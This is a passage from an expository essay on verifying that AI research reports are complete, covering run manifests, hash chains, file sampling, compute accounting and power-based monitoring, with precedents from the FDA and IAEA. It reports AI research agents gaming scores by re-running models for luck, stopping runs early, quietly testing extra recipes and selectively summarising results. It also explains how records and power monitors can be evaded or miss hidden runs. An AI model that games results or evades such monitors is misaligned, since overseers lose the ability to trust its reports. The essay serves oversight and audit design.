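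Marin has also preregistered predictions for single runs that are too expensive to repeat. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a model with 25 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Marin forecast the model's final loss to within 0.2% from much smaller models, using 300 times less computing than the run itself. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team registered a loss of 2.252 before training a later model with 129 billion parameters, and that the model reached a lower loss. A public forecast for a large run makes it hard to drop the run quietly or to redefine success afterwards, but it doesn't show how many smaller runs went into the forecast.

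AI agents can write a plan for every run, which most human researchers would find tedious. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes agents that invented training methods to reduce problems such as deception in small language models. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper describing the method, the data and the reasons for trying it. The system locked this text and later published it with the score. A second AI model compared the text with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially. The scoring program only accepted methods with this approval, so an agent had the same reason to register as a drug company that wants a journal to publish its trial.

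Freezing the description did not stop agents from trying for a lucky score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those 39, the agent had re-run the same model in the hope that noise would raise its score. One agent called it "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A plan for each run can't prevent this, because every re-run can follow its plan exactly. It helps to record how many attempts the agents made. Chen and colleagues state that each winning method was the best of roughly 150, so its score is biased upwards. If all 150 had been equally good, the winner's score would have been about 2.6σ too high. They therefore tested the winners on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems.

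### Can anyone plan exploratory work?

Much AI research consists of trying something, looking at the result and deciding what to try next. *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes how the team repeatedly changed the data and settings of its 8-billion-parameter model during training. While training a larger model, the team ran into an instability after about 70,000 steps and had to change its approach. Nobody could have listed those changes at the start, and forbidding them would have produced a worse model.

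Researchers can plan for some surprises. Vaccaro's template allows rules such as making the test easier if a pilot shows accuracy below 20%. *Implementing Adaptive Preregistration with Git and Github* describes a plan that starts out general and becomes more specific through dated updates, each recorded publicly. Neither approach helps with a problem that nobody anticipated, although the dates at least show when the plan changed.

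A more modest rule would let researchers explore freely and require them to register only the run that confirms the finding, along with its budget and stopping rule. Suppose a team tries 40 useless training recipes. The best will appear to be about 2.2 standard deviations better than average. The team then registers a test of that recipe with eight new seeds and promises to report the average. The earlier luck doesn't carry over, so the expected improvement is zero and the chance of a false success is 5%, just as if the team had tried only one recipe.

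The plan has to include the budget and the stopping rule. If the team can check its results after each of ten equal batches of runs and stop as soon as they are significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false success rises to about 19%. The team also has to register every confirming test, because one success is much weaker evidence after four failures. It could still rehearse the test privately before registering it. A checker can make that far less useful by choosing the seeds after the team has filed its plan, so that a test that succeeded by luck in rehearsal won't necessarily succeed again.

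Even if the exploration was messy, registering the confirming run is enough to test a claim that a particular recipe works under stated conditions. But a confirming run, like any re-run with new seeds, can't show where else the method failed. This matters most when a company reports that it looked for dangerous behaviour and found none, because the exploratory runs are then the evidence for the claim, and the checker needs a complete list of them.

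## What makes a list of runs complete?

To tell whether a list of runs is complete, a checker needs evidence from how the producer builds the list and from traces that runs leave outside it. The list alone can't show whether any runs are missing.

A *run manifest* is a list of every run in a project, including failed and abandoned ones. Unlike a preregistered plan, it records what a team did, so it can also cover exploratory work that nobody could have planned. The table shows a possible entry for one of the 20 runs that the team in the invented example did not report.

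| Field | Example | Who fills it in, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Run 47 | Software, at launch |
| Start time | 14 March, 09:12 | Software, at launch |
| Launched by | Research agent 3, supervised by a named researcher | Software, at launch |
| Code and data | Hash of the program and of each data file | Software, at launch |
| Settings and seed | Longest training, second mix of examples, seed 4 | Software, at launch |
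| Hardware | Eight GPUs on machine 12 | Software, at launch |
| Purpose | See whether longer training reduces deception further | Researcher or agent, at launch |
| End time and computing used | 11:40, 19.7 GPU-hours | Software, at the end |
| Outcome | Completed, deceptive answers up by 2 points, location of the saved model | Software, at the end |
| Reason, if abandoned | None | Researcher or agent, at the end |

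Most of these fields help a checker repeat the run or find its files. The end time can also show that somebody stopped a run early, perhaps after seeing a poor interim score. Prime Intellect tightened the rules of its experiment because AI agents in earlier trials had stopped runs much too soon. The name of whoever launched a run is useful only if it identifies one person or agent. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), non-binding guidance for drug manufacturers, objects to shared accounts for that reason.

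### Writing the entry before the result

If researchers fill in the manifest by hand at the end of the week, they already know which runs succeeded, and the failures are the easiest to forget. A program that writes its own entry when it finishes leaves no entry if it crashes. Software can avoid both problems by creating the entry before the run starts.

On shared computers, the job scheduler is well placed to do this. Researchers and agents submit jobs to this program, and it decides which machines will run them and when. It can record most of the fields automatically and block any job that has no stated purpose. When the job ends, for whatever reason, the scheduler adds the time and the computing used. If there is no result, the outcome stays blank and the checker can ask why. The FDA similarly advises drug laboratories to save the data from each test as soon as it ends, including incomplete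 and aborted tests, instead of waiting until a whole set is done.

However, one job can contain many runs. If a researcher reserves eight GPUs for a day and starts fifty short training runs on them, the scheduler records only one job. In Prime Intellect's experiment, agents trained models through a script that could repeat a recipe eight times. One agent rewrote its training program so that the eight repeats tested four different recipes, twice each. Anyone counting launches would have counted only one, but the script saved the exact code and all eight results, so a reader can still recover the four recipes. The software that starts each run inside a job therefore needs to write to the manifest too.

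Anyone who can edit the manifest can undo these precautions. The FDA recommends that people who can alter files and settings be independent of those responsible for the content. At an AI company, the team that runs the computers could look after the manifest, and research agents could be allowed to add entries but not change them.

### Making deletions visible

The simplest protection is to number the entries consecutively. If the list jumps from 22 to 24, the checker will ask about run 23. Laboratories have long done the same on paper, using bound notebooks with numbered pages, or numbered blank forms that somebody counts afterwards. But a team that deletes entry 23 from a computer file can easily renumber the rest.

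Hashes make renumbering detectable. Write eₙ for the nth entry and H for the hash function. The hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If the team alters entry 23, every hash from h₂₃ to h₆₀ changes. A checker who recomputes the chain will find that it no longer matches the stored hashes. The team can still defeat this check by replacing those stored hashes with new ones, which takes a fraction of a second.

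The team therefore also has to give the latest hash to an outsider. Once the outsider has h₃₀, the team can't change any of the first 30 entries without producing a different h₃₀. The outsider stores only 64 characters and learns almost nothing about the runs.

If the team deposits a hash only on Fridays, it can launch a run on Monday, dislike the result on Tuesday and remove the entry before the outsider has a hash that covers it. Depositing a hash at every launch prevents this, because the outsider then holds a commitment to the entry before the result exists. The outsider also has to accept only one chain from each producer. Otherwise, the team could keep two manifests and show the checker the better one.

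Certificate Transparency, a system for checking the identity of websites, uses these ideas on a very large scale. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a file from a certificate company. In 2011, hackers broke into a Dutch certificate company and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed public logs where anyone can look up a site's certificates.

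Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a certificate is among a million, the operator supplies about 20 hashes. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. An AI company could use the same kind of tree to prove that one run is on its manifest without revealing the others.

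These methods can show that nobody has altered or removed an entry since the last deposit, but none of them can show that every run got an entry. If the team in the invented example makes 40 runs through the scheduler and 20 on a separate machine, its manifest will have 40 correctly numbered entries and an unbroken chain, and every deposited hash will match.

Certificate Transparency's answer to this problem carries over only partly to experiments. Major browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that its issuer submitted it to the logs, so a forger has to expose a false certificate to use it. Similarly, a checker can disregard any run that has no entry from before its launch. But a team doesn't want to use its failed runs, so it loses nothing if the checker disregards them.

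A team with spare machines could do all 60 runs in private, then repeat only the 40 good ones through the scheduler. Preregistration has the same weakness. Using new seeds for the repeats would expose some of the runs that had succeeded by luck, but not those that succeeded because of their settings.

### Starting from the files

To find runs that never got an entry, the checker has to start outside the manifest, which is the purpose of reverse sampling. Suppose all 60 runs in the invented example left a model file in storage, but the manifest lists only 40. The checker picks 5 files at random and looks for each one on the manifest. The probability of finding at least one unlisted run is

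1 − C(40, 5) / C(60, 5) ≈ 0.88.

Re-running ten reported experiments could not have found an omitted run, and it used far more computing than checking the team's files against the list. The file check is less likely to find an omitted run if the team has deleted some of the unlisted files.

| Unlisted runs whose files survive | Chance of finding one by checking 5 files | Chance of finding one by checking 10 files |
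|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 69% | 92% |
| 5 | 46% | 73% |
| 1 | 12% | 24% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a checker picks five files at random and finds them all in the manifest, that is only weak evidence that the manifest is complete. In a very large store of files, this would still happen 5% of the time if 45% of the files were unlisted. To have the same 5% chance of missing the problem when only 5% of the files are unlisted, the checker would need to sample about 59 files. If the manifest includes the hash of every saved model, a program can compare all the files with it with little effort, and the checker needs a sample only where matching takes human judgement.

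Different kinds of runs leave different traces. Stored models can reveal training runs but not evaluations, which produce answers instead of a model. If the team evaluated a model through a commercial service, the service's bill may show the extra use. A scheduler's log includes jobs that crashed before saving anything, but the producer usually controls the log. A cloud company's bill comes from an outside party, but it may list only hours of machine time, not what the machines did.

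Some runs also leave more files than others. A long training run may save twenty copies of its model, while a run that fails in the first two minutes saves none. A checker who picks files at random will therefore tend to find long runs and can miss short failures.

Deleting the files defeats the method, and it may not look suspicious, because model files can take up hundreds of gigabytes and people often delete old ones to save space. An agreement to keep files for a fixed period would help, as would a rule that the manifest record every deletion. The checker should also get the list of files from whoever runs the storage system, because the research team could show one folder and not mention another. Deleting a file does not change how much computing the run used, so metered totals can be a further check.

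### The master schedule in drug laboratories

Since 1979, US rules have required laboratories that test the safety of drugs to keep a list of their studies. The rules followed a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), which in the 1970s was the country's largest private laboratory and ran more than a third of all toxicology tests done in private laboratories. IBT staff invented body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the rats, and replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. In 1983, a court convicted three former IBT employees of fraud.

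Most of the known misconduct at IBT was fabrication, which a list of studies would not have revealed. But one episode was closer to selective reporting. One IBT study of PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, gave less favourable results than the manufacturer, Monsanto, had hoped for. Monsanto then arranged for IBT to repeat some of the work to try to get better results. A regulator can recognise a repeat like this only if it knows about the first attempt.

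Under the 1979 rules, each laboratory's quality assurance unit keeps a master schedule of all the laboratory's safety studies. It lists each study's test substance, type, starting date, current status, sponsor and director. People in the unit can't check studies they work on. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987) made clear that a study goes on the schedule the day its director signs the plan, before anyone has a result.

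Abandoned studies need an explanation. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report* (1979) advised laboratories that dates alone did not adequately describe a study's status. It suggested entries such as "study terminated due to such-and-such".

The schedule has a large gap, however, because the same report allows laboratories to leave out studies they don't intend to use in an application to the FDA. An inspector can't easily disprove a claim about intentions. The FDA also described a major purpose of the schedule as helping managers make sure they had enough staff and space, so it wasn't designed mainly to expose missing studies.

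There is little evidence of how complete these schedules were in practice. According to the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984), 72% of the inspection reports the agency had evaluated since 1976 showed few or no substantial departures from the rules, 23% showed minor to significant ones and 4% showed major ones. These figures cover everything from animal care to equipment, and don't show how often inspectors looked for a study missing from the schedule, or found one.

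### Trial injections

FDA inspectors have found unreported tests by checking the records on a laboratory's instruments. Many drug tests use chromatography, which separates a sample into its ingredients and measures them. An analyst injects a little of the sample into a machine, and the machine's software records the injection. An inspector can compare those records with the tests the laboratory reported.

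The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026) describes an October 2025 inspection of Ava Inc., a drug manufacturer in Illinois. Inspectors found results from "trial injections" that were missing from the laboratory's notebooks. In one case, an analyst's trial injection gave a result outside the permitted range. The analyst made a second trial injection, then repeated the test and got a result inside the range. The company reported only that last result. In another case, both results were acceptable and the company reported the more favourable one.

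Ava replied that the trials were meant to check the equipment's condition and that the operator had broken company rules by not recording them. But one of the company's written procedures required a trial injection and excluded it from the raw data.

The inspectors were partly lucky, because analysts could delete data and several deleted test sequences happened to still be in a computer's recycle bin. For tests of active ingredients, the company had not saved the trial results in its testing system, but an activity log covering almost two years still had entries for samples run from a particular position. An analyst confirmed that this position was for trials.

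One instrument's records had the opposite problem. They showed no activity on eight days when, according to the laboratory's paperwork, staff had used the instrument to test drugs. The analyst said the system often crashed. Because a gap in an automatic log can have an innocent cause, such as a crash, it does not prove that the tests never took place.

Sometimes there is no log to inspect. FDA (2021) found that another laboratory had run its chromatography instruments without an audit trail, the automatic record of each test and change, from at least April 2018 until February 2021. Some of the staff who tested the drugs could switch the audit trail on and off.

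### An AI agent's own records

In Fujimura's study of AI-written research, each agent had to keep an append-only record, meaning it could add entries but was not supposed to remove any. The agent filed its plans before running the experiments that used them, marked which of its claims were exploratory, saved every request it made to another AI model, and listed the SHA-256 hash of every file. Fujimura also registered in advance that he would report every run for which he had sent a start message, whatever the result.

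These records helped an AI reviewer find selective reporting in the drafts. In one run, the agent had planned control tests with scrambled data, and these produced changes as large as the effect it was studying. The agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim in that case but didn't apply it in the draft's summary. After the review, it wrote that it had not established the effect. In another run, the summary opened with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results.

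The agents also made mistakes in their records. In three of the five runs, an agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura therefore took all times from the records of a separate agent that managed the runs. The agents used version-control software, which chains its entries with hashes much as described above, but the chain protects the history only if someone else has kept an earlier hash.

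Fujimura's count of runs also depends on what he counts as a run. Besides the development runs, he mentions six short trials that stopped once the agent had written its candidate questions, and says he did not count them. After seeing three of the results, he decided to count an earlier pilot as one of the five runs and did not make the last run he had planned. He discloses this change of plan as a deviation, so readers can judge whether it matters.

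### What a reader can calculate from a full list

If a manifest is complete, readers can correct a reported result for the number of attempts behind it. Suppose a team reports p = 0.004 for a new method. If that was its only test, the result is strong evidence. But if the team tested 60 useless methods, the chance that at least one would give a p-value that low is 1 − 0.996⁶⁰, or about 21%.

Prime Intellect published a ledger of all 153 of its agent runs. It gave most models at least three attempts, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. At that point, two attempts by the same model were typically about 54 training steps apart. If the attempts follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the best of three will look about 40 steps better than the model's average. The leading attempts by the top two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, were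 35 steps apart after 24 hours. Luck could easily explain that gap if one model had had three attempts and the other only one. The ledger shows how many attempts each model had.

In 2019, Dodge and colleagues proposed in *Show Your Work* that language researchers report the best score they would expect from a given number of trials, instead of only the best score they got. A reader with the full list can calculate this. Sort the N results from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_N. If someone picks k of the N runs at random, the expected value of the best one is

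E(k) = Σ vᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k), summing over i from k to N.

Each result's weight is proportional to the number of selections in which it is the best. Suppose a team tests two training methods ten times each. Method A reduces deception by 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5 points, and method B by 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 points.

| Number of runs someone can afford | Expected best result, method A | Expected best result, method B |
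|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

If a report gives only the best runs, method B looks better, by 9 points to 5, but method A is the better choice for anyone who can train only once. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern with real systems. In one comparison, a simple classifier did better than a neural network when researchers could run up to about ten trials, but worse when they could run more.

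The calculation goes wrong if the list is incomplete. If the team left out method B's four failures, B's average would rise from 2.8 to 4.7 points, and B would appear to be the better method even for a single run.

These corrections also assume the runs are unrelated. Sixty runs that differ only slightly offer fewer chances for a lucky result than sixty unrelated ones, so a correction for 60 will be too strict. The settings and purposes listed in the manifest can help a reader judge how similar the runs were.

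### Size, secrecy and debugging

A manifest is easy to store, since a million entries of two kilobytes each would take up two gigabytes, less than many single model files. Reading a million entries is much harder, even with AI auditors, which miss some faults and raise false alarms. A good index helps, because a checker with a question about one training method needs to see perhaps 60 runs. The FDA refused to let laboratories organise their master schedules by study number alone and required an index by substance, although its reason was that managers needed one to plan their resources.

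Drug laboratories complained about the cost of the new rules. The FDA quotes the president of a large laboratory who estimated in 1979 that the price of a long-term rat study had risen from about $80,000 to nearly $250,000 in three years, and that the rules caused half of the increase. But those rules covered the whole conduct of a study, including animal care. A manifest that software fills in should add much less to the cost of an AI experiment.

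Confidentiality is a more serious objection, since the settings and purposes of an AI company's runs would be valuable to its competitors. As with a confidential plan, the company could publish only hashes of the entries and show the entries themselves only to the checker. The FDA accepted a similar compromise in 1987, when it let laboratories replace a sponsor's name on the schedule with a code if they revealed the name to the FDA on request.

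Researchers may also write less frankly about why they abandoned a run if they know that outsiders will read it. The FDA decided in 1979 that its inspectors could examine the master schedule but would not routinely read the quality assurance unit's own inspection reports. An AI company might reduce this problem by similarly giving the checker the manifest while keeping internal criticism of its researchers' work private.

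Debugging is probably the easiest excuse for leaving a real experiment off the list. A team could label a run as debugging, then report it as an experiment if it succeeds and ignore it otherwise. According to the FDA, Ava generally reported its trial injections when they passed and disregarded them when the results were less favourable.

The FDA's data-integrity guidance tells laboratories to check their equipment with a standard solution. If they need to use a real sample, it should come from a different batch from the one they are testing. The result then can't help the tested batch pass, so the rule doesn't depend on anyone's stated intentions.

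AI researchers could follow the same principle by debugging with dummy questions or a tiny model. Any run that scored the real model on the real test questions would then count as an experiment, whatever its label. Some bugs appear only at full scale, so a few genuine debugging runs would also count as experiments, and the team could explain them in the manifest.

Debugging runs still need entries, but the entries can be brief. The FDA treated pilot studies similarly in 1979. It exempted them from the laboratory rules if the laboratory had labelled them as pilots, but companies still had to submit them with their applications.

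## Can computing records reveal runs that were never listed?

Every run uses computing, and deleting the run's files does not undo that use. A checker can therefore look for unlisted runs by comparing the computing a producer used with the amount its listed runs account for. Researchers call this *compute accounting*.

The usual unit is the *GPU-hour*, which is one graphics processor in use for one hour. Eight GPUs working for six hours use 48 GPU-hours. The balance is

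remainder = GPU-hours measured − GPU-hours explained by listed runs.

The measured figure for computing use has to come from a source other than the producer's list of runs, such as a cloud company's bill or a meter that the research team does not control. If the amount left after subtracting the listed runs is too small to hold any run that could change the conclusion, the list is complete enough. If it is larger, the producer has to explain the difference, which may or may not come from an unlisted run.

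Compute accounting comes from work on international treaties, where it was designed to verify limits on large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and deliberately excludes smaller projects. If declared work explains a high enough share of such a project's computing, too little is left for another project of that size. Using the method to audit research is an extension, and most of the difficulty comes from the difference in scale.

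### Twenty omitted runs on two scales

Suppose every run in the invented example uses 50 GPU-hours. The 40 reported runs account for 2,000 GPU-hours, but the project's meter shows 3,100, leaving 1,100 unexplained. The 20 omitted runs used 1,000 of these, and the other 100 went on debugging and idle machines.

The checker sees only the 1,100, but that figure limits how misleading the report can be. It could cover at most 22 more runs of the same size. If all 22 had failed, the method would have worked in 40 of 62 runs, or 65%, which is close to the true figure of 40 of 60, or 67%. The checker could not have found this limit by re-running the reported experiments.

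Now suppose the only meter covers a cluster of 1,000 GPUs that many projects share. In a 720-hour month, the cluster uses 720,000 GPU-hours. Even if listed runs account for 95% of that, 36,000 GPU-hours are left unexplained, too many for the same omission to stand out.

| What the account covers | GPU-hours measured | Remainder | Extra 50-hour runs that would fit | Project's success rate if all of them had failed |
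|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project, with 40 runs listed | 3,100 | 1,100 | 22 | 65% |
| The project, with all 60 runs listed | 3,100 | 100 | 2 | 65% |
| The whole cluster, with 5% unexplained | 720,000 | 36,000 | 720 | 5% |

The 20 omitted runs used 0.14% of the cluster's computing, so the omission would stand out only if the records explained more than 99.8% of it. If 5% of the computing is left unexplained, an account can rule out an omission of 1,000 GPU-hours only if it covers less than 20,000 GPU-hours in total, or about 28 GPUs running for a month. Checking small safety experiments therefore requires a separate account of each project's computing.

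A project account is simplest when the project has its own machines or a fixed budget. Owen and Bye, for example, gave each of their AI agents a fixed allowance of GPU time, so they knew the total that each agent's runs had to add up to. On a shared cluster, the scheduler has to assign every job to a project, and a job may end up under the wrong project or none, so the checker also needs to search the cluster's log for other jobs that the same people or agents launched, or that used the project's model or data.

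### How much computing should the listed runs have used?

A team can also hide unlisted runs by overstating how many GPU-hours its listed runs used. If it claims 77.5 GPU-hours for each of the 40 listed runs, the claimed usage adds up to all 3,100 GPU-hours. The checker therefore also needs an independent estimate of the GPU-hours used per run.

No simple measurement shows how much computing a chip has done. Baker and colleagues note that *utilisation*, the share of a chip's possible calculations that it performs, can be anything from less than 1% to about 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the code. They propose three ways to estimate total computing use and how much of it the declared work accounts for.

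| Option | Total use | Use explained by declared work |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assume efficient code | Count the hours for which chips were active | Declared operations ÷ (the chip's peak operations per hour × an efficient level of utilisation) |
| B. Estimate operations from measurements | Convert electric power or similar readings into operations | Declared operations × an allowance for repeated calculations |
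| C. Match physical patterns | Count the hours for which chips were active | Count the hours in which power use or data traffic looked as it should for the declared work |

Option A assumes that the producer's code is fast, so that the producer cannot blame extra hours on slow code. This can cause false alarms. Suppose an honest team made only 40 runs, used 2,000 GPU-hours and achieved 40% utilisation. If the checker assumes 50%, each run accounts for only 40 of the 50 GPU-hours it used. That leaves 400 GPU-hours unexplained, as if some runs were missing. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a level of utilisation that producers can reach in practice, and helping them reach it.

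Option B starts from energy. If P(t) is the power a chip draws at time t and k(t) is the number of operations it completes per unit of energy, the total between times a and b is

operations = ∫ P(t) × k(t) dt, from a to b.

The allowance is needed because training programs often calculate an intermediate result twice instead of storing it. If the hardware does four operations for every three the model needs, a checker who ignores this repetition will find a quarter of an honest team's computing unexplained. Running a finished model normally involves no such repetition, so this option suits evaluations better than training.

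For option C, the checker has to know what the declared work should look like from outside. One way to learn this is to run the same work on similar hardware under the checker's control.

Re-running can also confirm how much computing declared work used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that data centres keep registries of what their chips do. An inspector would repeat parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Once the inspector has confirmed enough of the registry, the operator can argue that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a forbidden training run.

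A checker who spot-checks 10 of the 40 reported experiments by re-running them on the same kind of hardware also learns how long they take. If the experiments average 50 GPU-hours with a standard deviation of 5, the estimated total for all 40 will have a standard error of about 55 GPU-hours, or roughly one run. This makes it harder to hide an omitted run by overstating the GPU-hours used by the reported ones.

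AI hardware could eventually record the work each chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof case that would hold an AI chip and a second processor. The second processor would sign a receipt for each piece of work, recording the data involved and the number of operations. Software could add up the receipts from many chips and confirm a total without revealing the details. The processor could also certify that a chip was idle. If certified work and certified idle time add up to the chips' full capacity, none was left for an unlisted run on those chips.

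Petrie and colleagues present this as a rough sketch with unsolved technical problems, such as how to count operations across many chips without double-counting. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list protection against physical tampering and chip owners' privacy among the open questions.

### Tests with power meters and current probes

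Without such chips, a checker who distrusts the producer's software can measure the hardware from outside. Three studies from late 2026 tested how much these measurements reveal.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 GPUs to calculate how much undeclared computing a power reading could miss. Computing can go unnoticed because operations differ in how much energy they use. In their tests, one operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the range was 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, so the amount of computing behind the same reading could vary by a factor of two.

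They express the result as a share of what the chip could have done in the whole period, using the declared number format.

| What the checker knows | Most undeclared computing the reading cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Also that any undeclared work resembles two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
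| Also that the chip was active throughout | 0.059 |

The top figure can exceed 1 because some other formats are faster than the declared one. All the figures are theoretical worst cases. In a practical test of the top row's situation, Kimpson and colleagues showed that at least 0.41 could go unnoticed. The lower rows also require the checker to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it from outside is ready for use. If the checker doesn't know the clock speed, the figure stays at about 1 even when they re-run the declared work.

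Even the most favourable figure is too coarse for detecting unlisted research runs. If 5.9% also applied to a whole cluster, which the study does not establish, 1,000 GPUs could do about 42,000 GPU-hours' worth of undeclared work in a month at full speed, enough for about 850 runs of the size in the example.

Power readings can also reveal training through their pattern rather than their total. When many GPUs train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe a program they wrote to track this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the program detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that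 rate, a facility with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day. In the hardest case of deliberate hiding, the program missed training in up to 73% of five-minute readings. Over a full day, it caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

All of those readings came from a computer simulation, not a real data centre. The simulation shows why the method does not work for small experiments. One large job took 90% of the power for AI work, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The smaller jobs were present whether or not the large one was a training run, so the program learned to treat them as background, which would also include the 20 omitted runs.

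The most recent study used real hardware and detected much shorter jobs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He trained a program only on recordings in which the GPU was doing something permitted, either answering requests with a language model or sitting idle. The program then flagged anything that looked different.

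The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was busy for only about half an hour of that time. The program raised no alarm in that half-hour, but the test was too short to rule out a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean more than 100 an hour across 1,000 GPUs.

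The program needs a recording of every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the program raised an alarm for almost all idle time. Other faults in the recordings made it miss training with no alarm. He therefore recommends that the checker be present when the recordings are made and regularly test the program with known training.

In a research project, training is the permitted work. An omitted run with a new seed would draw almost the same current as a reported one, so a program that looks for unfamiliar patterns would accept both. The probe could still show when the GPU was busy, and the checker could then look for activity outside the start and end times on the run manifest. None of the three studies tested this.

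These methods also assume an opponent who will work very hard to deceive, such as a government breaking a treaty. A research team is more likely to have started some jobs outside its usual software and forgotten them. A usage log from the cluster's operators would reveal most of those jobs with little effort. External sensors are worthwhile only if the checker suspects the producer has falsified the log.

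### Most research computing does not go into released models

Verifying limits on large training runs means watching for the biggest jobs, but most of the computing that AI companies use for research and development goes to other work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on final training runs, which produced the models they released.

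| Company | Period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77% to 90% includes experiments, data that models generated for training, and models the companies never released. The estimates don't separate safety experiments from other research.

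The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published when they listed their shares. OpenAI's total is less certain because Epoch AI estimated it from press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors, including projections for the last months of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was only part of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. The percentages are also rough. Without one family of video models, whose cost is particularly uncertain, MiniMax's would fall from 22.6% to about 12%.

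Epoch AI puts the typical price of an hour on an Nvidia H100 GPU at $2. At that price, OpenAI's research and development in 2024 used about 2.5 billion GPU-hours. A 5% remainder would be 125 million GPU-hours, while the 20 omitted runs would have used 1,000, at a cost of $2,000. The totals are still growing, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

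Experiments are also harder to account for than final runs. Denain and Wu point out that companies try to keep their machines busy throughout a final run, whereas research involves failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Auditors of research therefore have to account for the larger and less orderly part of the computing.

### What nuclear inspectors changed after 1991

Nuclear inspectors learned that a country's records can match the material they find and still omit an entire programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. For decades, its inspectors concentrated on the material each country had declared, comparing a facility's records with what was there, much as a checker compares a reported run with its log.

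In 1991, soon after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had an extensive secret nuclear weapons programme. A year later, they had difficulty verifying North Korea's first declaration of its nuclear material, as the IAEA recounts.

From 1992, the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed in a series of decisions that inspections must give assurance of both the "correctness" and the "completeness" of declarations. According to an IAEA paper for its General Conference, the agency's staff presented "Programme 93+2" in December 1993, a plan to assess the technical, financial and legal aspects of stronger inspections. According to a later IAEA account, this work led to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the board approved in May 1997 to improve the agency's ability to detect secret activities.

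The new approach added evidence from outside the accounts. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from a US national laboratory, covers two of the methods. Environmental sampling, which is in effect reverse sampling for nuclear material, checks surfaces or the surroundings for traces of it. Special inspections go beyond the routine visits.

Compute accounting covers only the machines it monitors. For Baker and colleagues, completeness therefore means both accounting for everything that known data centres did and establishing that there are no hidden ones. Even without a secret data centre, a research team can keep runs out of the records by using a university's cluster or a rented machine.

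### What a project's account can miss

Rented machines are less of a problem than they sound, because their owners keep records. OpenAI owned little of its own computing in 2024, and MiniMax used only cloud services for its research, so outside companies had bills for most of what those two used. The difficulty is finding every supplier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total use to the US government twice a year, calculated as

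operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

It adds that cloud companies would probably have to share information, because a customer could spread its work over several of them. That proposal is meant to enforce chip export restrictions, and a half-yearly total for a whole company would not reveal 20 small runs. A research checker would need bills for each project and a way to find suppliers the team did not mention. The checker could look for those suppliers in the producer's payments, as financial auditors do.

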